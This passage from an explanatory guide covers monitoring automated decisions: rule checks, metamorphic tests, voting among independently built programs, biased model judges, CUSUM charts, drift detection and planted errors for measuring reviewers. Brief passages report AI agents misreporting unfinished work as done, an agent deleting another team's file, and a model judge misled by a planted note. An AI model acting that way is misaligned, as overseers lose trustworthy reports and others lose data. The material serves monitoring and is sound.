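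It is less clear which warning signs should prompt a monitor to visit a site. Cochrane combined two studies of visits prompted by central analysis of the data, which is triage applied to whole hospitals. Monitors were 1.83 times as likely to find major problems on these visits as on regular ones, but the 95% interval ran from 0.51 to 6.55, so the warning signs may have been no better than a fixed timetable. In another study in the review, monitoring found major problems for 6.4% of patients at sites that had yearly visits and 3.8% at sites that had only central and local checks. The visits cost about $2 million. Without them some problems would have stayed hidden, but none of those missed seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

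## Automatic checks on each output

Clerks who read a tenth of the insurer's 10,000 decisions leave the rest unchecked, however well they choose which ones to read. A program can check all of them before any letter goes out. It doesn't have the correct answers, so it has to compare each output with something else.

| Method | What the check compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
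| Rules | An output with conditions that every right answer meets | Missing records and impossible values | Wrong answers that meet the conditions |
| Metamorphic tests | Outputs for two related inputs | Answers that contradict each other | Answers that are wrong in the same way |
| A second system | Two separately built systems' outputs for one input | Mistakes that only one system makes | Mistakes that both make |
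| A model judge | An output with an AI model's opinion of it | Faults that no simple rule describes | Faults the judge would make itself |
| Checking the result | An agent's report with the actual files, accounts or records | Work reported but not done | Side effects nobody thought to check |

### Rules that every right answer meets

The simplest rule is that every record entering the system must be accounted for. If 10,000 claims arrive and the software pays 8,200, refuses 1,700 and holds 90 for more information, ten are missing. This reconciliation check would have exposed the lost Covid-19 results on the first day. Comparing the total amount of money as well as the number of records would reveal an amount that changed during processing.

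Other rules limit which values are allowed. They can catch a body temperature of 370°C, which is probably 37.0°C without its decimal point, or a repair dated before the accident. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists similar checks on incoming data, including whether every field is present, correctly formatted and up to date.

A program can also check that a cited source exists. The New York lawyer whose brief cited six non-existent cases could have searched for them in a legal database and found none of them. However, this check would not catch a real case that is irrelevant to the argument.

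Most of these rules would also pass the insurer's wrong refusals, because a refusal letter with a valid policy number and a plausible date looks like any other. Rules are more useful when they compare records from separate sources. The outdated table lists a policy as lapsed, but the bank's records show that the customer is still paying for it. If someone had written a rule that no policy listed as lapsed should have a payment this month, it would have stopped the first wrong refusal.

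There is little evidence on how many errors such checks catch in practice. Naveed and colleagues' review included 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested their method or tool on a live system.

### Changing the input in a known way

People may know how a system's output should change when its input changes, even if nobody knows the right output. A metamorphic test runs the system on an input, runs it again after changing the input in a way that should have a known effect, and compares the two outputs. If the insurer's software approves a £900 repair, it should still approve the repair when the claimant's name is different. If the bill rises by £100 and stays within the policy's limit, the payment should rise by £100.

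Such a test could find the outdated table entry before it harmed a customer. Engineers would resubmit one valid claim under every policy code that offers the same cover. The decision should be the same each time, so any refusal would point to the faulty code.

The method also works on other people's software. Some public data services ignore a filter they don't recognise and return the total count for all species. A program could detect this by requesting counts of human records, mouse records and all records. Three identical counts would show that the filter did nothing.

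A metamorphic test can't find an error that affects both outputs equally. If the software deducts last year's excess from every claim, raising the bill by £100 still raises the payment by £100, so the test passes even though both payments are wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied a similar idea to language models. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. But if a model accepts the second claim and rejects the first, its answers are wrong but consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from confident, correct answers.

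The researchers ran pairs of models on the same claims and examined the false ones that both accepted. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that contradictions in the models' written answers exposed 30% to 78% of these shared errors. The check is weakest for models trained to answer consistently, because they rarely contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

### Building a second system

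Another way to test an answer is to have a separately built system work it out again and raise an alarm if the two answers differ. How much this helps depends on how often the two systems make the same errors.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. Out of 1,000 errors, 100 get past the first check. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all errors get through both. But those 100 may be harder to detect than most, and if the second check misses half of them, 5% of all errors get through. Testing each check separately would not distinguish these cases, because the second check misses 10% of all errors in both.

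Gorbett and colleagues give a general formula. If the checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

**m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))**

If two checks each miss 10% of failures, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That share is 5% when the correlation is about 0.44. At a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing and 10% of failures get through.

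The case for letting separately written programs vote depends on the assumption that they fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million.

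Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such tests. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis or geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. Others missed one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times for that reason and another failed 37 times, all in cases where the first also failed.

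About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested possible reasons but left them for further study. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared ones. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

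Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original conclusion covered only one small program, and it was that voting may provide less reliability than the theory predicts, not that voting never works.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the same specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed the same test in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

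Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all failures. The shared mistake was harder to outvote, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar result on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain it would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

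A second system also doesn't help if both rely on the same wrong information. If the insurer built new claims software and connected it to the same policy table, the new software would refuse the same customers.

### Asking another model

Rules and recalculation don't work well for open-ended outputs such as letters or medical summaries, so developers increasingly use a model judge to grade them against written criteria. A judge is cheap enough to run on every output, but its grades can be wrong too.

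How often LLM judges agree with people depends on the subject. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result in which strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time in general chat. In dietetics and mental health, agreement with experts has often been only around 65%, according to research cited in *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026). In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that, where judges had been compared with experts, agreement was often moderate or strong but varied a lot between tasks.

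An LLM judge can give the same output the same grade every time and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose grades were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

Judges also have known biases: they may prefer the first of two answers, the longer one, the more fluent one, or one written by a related model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 such biases and found an overall susceptibility of 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers can reduce some of these biases by shuffling the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each one and keeping them to similar lengths.

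These steps won't help when the judge would have made the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer.

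Adding more judges helps less than it seems it should. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

**k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so not every "error" was a plain mistake.

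Other subjects show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right.

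Choosing a judge from a different company may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from signals inside the models and found that errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within a family and 8.9% across families. In their data, a more accurate second model helped more than a less similar one.

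### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A biased judge can still help to measure an error rate, if people grade some of the same outputs. The technique is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

**θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)**

Here p̂ is the judge's average grade on the many outputs that only it has graded. People and the judge have both graded another m outputs, chosen at random. For each of these, Yⱼ is the person's grade and Ŷⱼ is the judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The sum measures how much too high the judge's grades are on average, and the formula subtracts that from p̂ to give the estimate θ̂.

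*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, shows why the correction matters. A model judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of answers, but the judge passed only 62.1% while the humans passed 72.0%, because the judge was stricter about answers that were right but vague. The average of Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ is −9.9 points, so if the judge passed 62.1% of a new batch, the corrected estimate would be 72.0%.

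If people graded 500 answers in those proportions and the judge graded another 10,000, the margin of error would be about 3 points, compared with nearly 4 from the 500 human grades alone. People would have to grade about 850 answers to reach the same precision without the judge.

When errors are rare, using a judge can increase the amount of human grading needed. Suppose 1% of the insurer's decisions are wrong, and a judge flags 70% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Most of its flags are false alarms, which add noise to the correction, so the insurer would need more than twice as many human grades as it would without the judge. A tuned version of the method multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, here about a quarter. The insurer would then need about a sixth fewer human grades than it would without the judge.

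The correction is only as good as the human grades, and it fails if people grade just the cases that the judge found suspicious. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier results, though newer ones relax this. The method also corrects only the average, so a wrong refusal that the judge passed will still go out.

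### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent can report work as done when it isn't, so it is better to check the result than to rely on the report. If the agent says it paid a garage £900, a program can look for the payment in the bank's records. If it says it copied 200 customer records, the program can count them in the new database and compare their contents with the originals. The program should read the bank's records or the database directly, because an agent that is wrong about its work will probably also be wrong in its log.

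The program also has to check what should have stayed the same. Comparing lists of the files from before and after the task would have exposed the agent that freed disk space by deleting another team's file. Naveed and colleagues likewise warn that an agent's final answer may not show that the agent left the task half-finished or took an unsafe action to reach a correct result.

Some developers use a model judge that can inspect files or run programs before it reaches a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys these systems. Such a judge can still reach the wrong verdict after seeing the right evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but failed the work because a note from a supposed expert had wrongly suggested a problem. Without the note, the judge gave the same work a score of 0.99. The note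 would not have affected a plain comparison of the rows, so a model judge is best kept for questions that such a comparison can't answer.

Checking the result afterwards is too late to stop a payment to the wrong person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends checks before an action, during it and across the series of steps, with stronger checks when the stakes are high or the action is hard to reverse. For a payment, that could mean matching the account number against the invoice before the money is sent.

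### Teams of agents

A check is useful only if somebody runs it, and agents in a team may each leave it to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets.

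Programs built by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's results on one task are therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same models will do on another.

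In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Each agent tended to keep to its own part. Across all five models, programs by a single agent caught 24 points more sepsis cases than programs by teams. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is an association, and it relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. The association was much weaker in the news task.

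Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was also unreliable. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked better, though not for every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements, which the manager gave to every agent before work began. For all five models, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent in the sepsis task.

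## Statistical monitoring of the whole output stream

Wrong refusals that pass every individual check may still show up in the totals. If the insurer usually refuses about 1,700 of its 10,000 claims a month and then refuses 2,100, something has probably changed, even though nobody yet knows which refusals are wrong.

The insurer can measure almost immediately what comes in (the types of claim, the size of the bills, the missing fields), what goes out (the refusal rate, the average payment) and the software's confidence scores. A day or two later it can calculate how often clerks overturned the decisions they reviewed. This override rate can rise because the software has got worse or because a stricter clerk has joined, and it can stay flat while errors rise if clerks defer to the software. Correct answers from audits or appeals take longest to arrive, but they are the only direct evidence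 of errors.

A total can also hide a fault that affects few cases. Suppose ten claims a month arrive under the outdated policy code and the software refuses them all, instead of the usual one or two. The monthly total rises by about eight, but chance alone moves it up or down by about 38. If the insurer counts refusals separately for each code, the fault is obvious, because ten refusals in a row would happen by chance about once in 50 million tries. But an insurer that watches a thousand codes can't raise an alarm whenever three claims in a row are refused, because that happens by chance about once in 200 tries.

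These comparisons also use only the system's own past as a baseline. If the table entry was already out of date when the insurer calculated its normal refusal rate, that rate includes the wrong refusals, so they won't stand out.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

The oldest tool for this is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Labs in the 1920s for use in factories. Suppose clerks audit 200 randomly chosen claims a week. If the error rate is 1%, they should find two errors on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the chance variation) of about 1.4. The usual rule is to raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means seven errors or more. If the error rate hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 230 weeks. If the rate triples, the expected count rises to six errors a week, and the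 alarm comes after two and a half weeks on average.

The control chart treats each week separately, so a long run of weeks with five or six errors would never set it off. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the excess forward from one week to the next:

**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)**

Here x(t) is the number of errors found in week t, and k is an allowance set between the normal level and the level that would cause concern. A week with more than k errors raises the sum S, and a week with fewer lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. For counts of rare errors, the best allowance for detecting a rise from a to b is (b − a) / ln(b/a), which is about 3.6 for a rise from 2 to 6.

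Suppose k is 3.6, h is 6, and clerks find 5, 6 and 6 errors in three successive weeks. The sum rises from 0 to 1.4, then 3.8, then 6.2, so it passes h and triggers the alarm in the third week, although no week reached seven errors. Three weeks is about the average wait for an alarm after a rise from two errors a week to six. A lower h shortens the wait but produces more false alarms.

| Alarm limit h | Average wait after errors rise from 2 to 6 a week | Average time between false alarms |
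|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 weeks | 1 year |
| 4 | 2.5 weeks | 9 years |
| 6 | 3.4 weeks | 85 years |

A limit of 6 is very cautious for a single chart but makes more sense for an organisation that runs a hundred, which would still have a false alarm about once a year. With a limit of 4, the CUSUM is as fast as the ordinary chart and gives about half as many false alarms.

The advantage of a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart over an ordinary control chart is greater when the change is small. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares the two on individual measurements. After a shift of one standard deviation, the ordinary chart takes 44 measurements on average to raise an alarm and the CUSUM takes about 10. After a shift of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart is slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

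The waits in the table assume that clerks catch every error they see. If they catch 70%, they record only 4.2 errors a week after the change instead of six. Because 4.2 is barely above the allowance, the average wait with h at 6 grows to about nine weeks. The insurer should therefore choose k from the counts its clerks record.

The normal level is also only an estimate. If clerks find 20 errors in ten weeks, the true average could be three a week instead of two. A chart with a limit of 6 would then give a false alarm every year or so, not every 85 years.

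Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used CUSUM to monitor the gap in error rates between groups of simulated patients. At their reference alarm limit, the monitor gave 27 false alarms and missed eight real changes. Both kinds of mistake depended much more on which simulated patients were in the data than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one set of patients did not carry over to another.

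Results on medical images are more encouraging. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tested CUSUM on a breast-cancer detection model using public data. CUSUM detected a sudden change of 1.5 standard deviations in the model's rate of negative results within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Slow deterioration would be harder to detect. Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a tool that calculates suitable settings and the likely detection delay from the false-alarm rate its user will accept.

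### Detecting a change in the inputs

When correct answers are slow to arrive, an organisation can watch the incoming cases instead. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category then (pᵢ) and now (qᵢ):

**PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)**

Suppose car claims fall from 60% to 45% of the total, phone claims rise from 10% to 25%, and home claims stay at 30%. The population stability index for this shift is about 0.18. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. These cut-offs are a convention and have no fixed relation to harm. The index also can't be calculated when a category had no cases before, such as the insurer's first claims for electric bicycles, unless someone substitutes a small number for zero.

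A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of cases would be if both came from the same population. For amounts such as repair bills, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of bills below each amount in the two sets and finds the largest gap. If 50% of last month's bills were below £800 and only 47% of this month's are, the gap is at least three percentage points. With 10,000 claims in each month, a gap of about two points is enough for an alarm at the usual 5% level. With a million in each, 0.2 points is enough, so ordinary inflation could trigger an alarm. An insurer that ran such tests on 50 unrelated features every week would have two or three false alarms a week if nothing had changed.

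The CUSUM can also monitor inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes common settings of half a standard deviation for the allowance and four standard deviations for the limit. As with audit results, a higher limit reduces false alarms but slows detection.

A real change in the inputs may do no harm. If the insurer's software is wrong on 0.5% of phone claims and 1.2% of all others, the rise in phone claims lowers its overall error rate from 1.13% to 1.025%. An alarm would correctly indicate that the inputs had changed, but anyone who took it as a sign of worse decisions would be mistaken.

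*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. D3M samples many variations of a model's last layer that are consistent with what the model learned in training. These variations should disagree more on cases the model handles badly. For each of many batches of familiar cases, D3M first records the highest rate at which any variation disagrees with the main model. It raises an alarm if the highest rate on a new batch exceeds nearly all of the recorded rates.

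The tests used heart-disease records, two image sets and a hospital dataset for predicting death within 14 days. D3M gave few false alarms for harmless changes and detected harmful ones about as well as competing methods. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the change and the correct answers, and unlabelled cases alone cannot confirm those assumptions.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

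The phone-claim calculation is a simple form of importance weighting, which takes old cases with known answers and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. The estimate is right if the software's error rate on each kind of claim has stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as the common assumption of such methods: the mix of cases changes, but the relation between a case and its correct answer does not. Importance weighting also needs old cases that resemble the new ones, so it can't estimate accuracy on electric bicycle claims if the insurer has never settled one.

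Other methods use the model's confidence. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes three of them:

- Average confidence takes the mean confidence as the estimated accuracy. If the software is 97% confident on average, the estimate is 97%.
- Difference of confidences uses the change in confidence between old and new cases to estimate how far accuracy has fallen.
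- Average thresholded confidence sets a cut-off on old cases so that the share above it matches the known accuracy. If 99% of old claims were above the cut-off and 96% of new ones are, the estimate is 96%.

All three fail if the model becomes less accurate without becoming less confident. Raw confidence also tends to be too high, and applying the same correction to every kind of answer can make it less accurate when one answer is rare. For example, a fraud model that labels nearly every claim honest may be overconfident about honest claims and underconfident about fraudulent ones.

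*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates a model's performance by correcting its confidence separately for each class of answer and combining several confidence scores. In 6,572 test settings across six tasks, it cut the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification and by more than half on outlining objects in images, compared with earlier methods. These relative gains don't show how close the estimates came to the model's true performance. The tests also concentrated on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, which are very different from a new kind of fraud.

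Accuracy estimates based only on a model's own outputs can become less reliable when the data shift, which is when they are most needed. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the shift amplifies the model's biases. They got better estimates by comparing the model's predictions with a blend of those predictions and a large general-purpose model's. This helps only where the second model doesn't make the same mistakes.

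Having a small number of correct answers reduces the need for assumptions about the model's calibration. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that monitors with no correct answers can guarantee a false-alarm rate only by making such assumptions. Its method predicts the missing answers and corrects the predictions with a small labelled sample, as prediction-powered inference does for a model judge. The paper demonstrates the method on image classification, a language model graded by a model judge, and cleaning up telecoms signals.

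### Changes that inputs and outputs cannot reveal

Suppose convincing fake photographs raise the share of fraud among claims with photographs from 2% to 20%. The software still receives the same mix of claims, makes the same mix of decisions and gives them the same confidence scores.

A monitor that uses only claims and decisions receives the same data whether or not fraud has risen, so it will raise alarms equally often in both cases. If it gives one false alarm a year when fraud has not risen, it will also give one a year when fraud has risen, and the rise will not be what triggered it. No choice of statistic or threshold changes this. An accuracy estimate based on the same data will also be identical in both cases although the true accuracy differs, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

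Catching the fraud requires new evidence, such as a call to the garage that supposedly made the repair. A second model doesn't help if it works from the same claims, and neither do the first model's internal signals, which it also calculates from those claims. The weekly audit will catch the fraud only if clerks make such inquiries, because clerks who just look at the same photographs will approve the same claims.

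Real changes usually affect the inputs too. Fraudsters may, for example, claim larger sums or choose particular garages, which an input monitor could detect. But an organisation can't know in advance that a new problem will show up in the inputs.

### What organisations monitor in practice

There is little evidence that these methods work in daily use. The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found nine approaches and tools with live tests, 24 with only offline or controlled tests, and 45 with no formal evaluation. Forty-two of those 45 came from outside the academic literature, mostly from the websites of monitoring tools. An unevaluated tool may still work well, but a buyer has little evidence beyond the seller's claims.

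Only two of the review's 94 sources monitored concept drift, the kind of change that the fake photographs cause. This count probably understates the attention drift gets, since many other sources tracked accuracy against known outcomes, which can also reveal it. No source covered a whole system from incoming data to business results. The most common complaint, in 31 sources, was the difficulty of tracing a problem to its cause.

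*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups in which 37 people from banks, online shops and technology companies discussed their monitoring. Predictions were the most widely tracked signal, in six of the seven groups. Five groups tracked the inputs as the model received them, and four tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses.

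Some faults lasted a long time. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a surge of false positives to a changed setting in how it loaded source data. Companies recorded such changes but had not linked the records to the alarms, so engineers had to search for the connection by hand. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", because they were the ones who noticed strange results.

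False alarms were a common problem. One team reduced them by ignoring changes unless several signals moved together, such as when an input had more missing values and predictions also shifted. This filters out a lot of noise, but it would also miss a fault that moved only one signal.

A few teams dealt with missing outcomes by deliberately not acting on their predictions for a small share of cases. For example, a fraud team that lets some suspicious payments through can learn whether they were fraudulent, which it couldn't if it blocked them all. Other teams said regulation or the risk of losses ruled this out. Leest and colleagues relied on what people said they did and did not inspect the dashboards or incident records. People who volunteer to discuss monitoring may also take it more seriously than most.

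### Responding to an alarm

Someone should decide how to respond to an alarm before the first one occurs. The insurer's first step is to pause the outputs that could do harm. If the errors found in the audit are all wrong refusals, it might hold refusal letters for a day while payments continue. Holding a letter does little harm if the alarm is false, whereas a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

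Next, engineers can return to the last version known to work. This helps if an update caused the trouble, but not if the old version reads the same faulty policy table or if fraudsters have changed their methods. Engineers therefore need to restore the data and settings along with the program, and then check that the errors stop. Retraining the model straight away is riskier. One practitioner in the focus groups described a model that retrained on a temporary event and did worse once the event was over.

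Full review should resume at the same time, because nobody yet knows whether the old version has solved the problem. More than one fault can be active at once, as Anthropic found with three overlapping bugs in 2025. Restarting the CUSUM with the sum at half the alarm limit instead of zero can also make it more sensitive after the restart. In the textbook's example, this cuts the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430.

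The insurer decides about 2,300 claims a week, so an error rate of 3% for three weeks means about 200 wrong decisions have already taken effect. The audits in the earlier example found only 17 of them. The insurer has to recheck every claim decided since it last had good evidence that the system was working, starting with those where a mistake does the most harm.

The last week in which the CUSUM was zero gives a first estimate of when the fault began, but the fault may have started earlier. Even after errors have risen to an average of six a week, clerks will find two or fewer in about 6% of weeks, so one audit with few errors doesn't show that the fault was absent that week. It is safer to search from the end of the last full review. If engineers trace the fault to one policy code, they can check claims under that code first. They can stop there only if that code accounts for the extra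 errors the audits found.

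## Measuring what reviewers and monitors miss

When an audit finds nothing wrong, either the software made no mistakes or the reviewers missed them. A lack of alarms from a monitor is just as ambiguous, because a broken monitor raises none either. If an insurer's clerks find 7 wrong refusals in 1,000 claims, the true number is 7 if they catch every error, 10 if they catch 70%, and 28 if they catch 25%. To estimate the true number, the insurer has to measure separately what share of errors the clerks catch.

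### Planting known errors

The most direct way is to use seeded errors. The insurer takes 100 valid claims, changes each decision to a wrong refusal and mixes them into the clerks' normal work. Suppose clerks catch 70 of these and also find 42 real errors. The estimated number of real errors is

**real errors found / share of seeded errors caught**

which is 42 / 0.7 = 60, so about 18 real errors escaped. With 100 seeds, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 79%, which puts the real total between 53 and 70. If the insurer had planted only ten errors and clerks had caught seven, the range would be 45 to 121.

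A clerk who objected to every refusal would catch every seeded error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend including cases known to be correct and counting the false alarms on them. If nobody confirms which of the clerks' objections are right, the insurer can correct for both kinds of mistake:

**error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

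If clerks flag 70% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones, and they flag 2.68% of all claims, the error rate is (2.68 − 2) / (70 − 2), or 1%. Dividing 2.68% by 0.7 would overestimate the error rate at 3.8%, because most of the flags are false alarms.

Similarly, companies that pay people to label data for machine learning mix in items whose correct label they already know, and stop using labellers who get too many wrong. These are often items that experts agree on, so a labeller may do worse on the ambiguous items that make up the rest of the job.

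### Threat image projection at airports

Many airports routinely use seeded errors to test their security screeners. Threat image projection (TIP) adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether TIP inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. In the US version described in Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the system stopped the conveyor belt after a miss and displayed an instruction to search the bag.

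Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener's score needed about 100 projected threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 projected threats on average.

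The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in these tests, so TIP can separate stronger screeners from weaker ones. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, lower than their TIP scores, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

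Some projected threats are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag. Screeners who learn to look for these flaws may improve their scores without getting better at finding real weapons. Average TIP scores rose during the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the pictures.

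### How planted errors affect attention

Seeding also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers catch a larger share of them, because people tend to miss rare errors. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours and 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*.

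*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined where this benefit comes from. Students searched displays of letters for a rare T or O, and the researchers added displays that always contained a target. In an experiment that tracked eye movements, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Students looked first at letters that resembled the target used most often in the added displays, but they didn't look at more letters before giving up.

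In another of these experiments, the planted targets were all of one kind, and people got no better at finding the other kind. If the insurer plants only misread dates, its clerks may get better at checking dates but no better at noticing an outdated policy code. The measured catch rate may also fall once the planting stops, because the planted errors helped keep it high.

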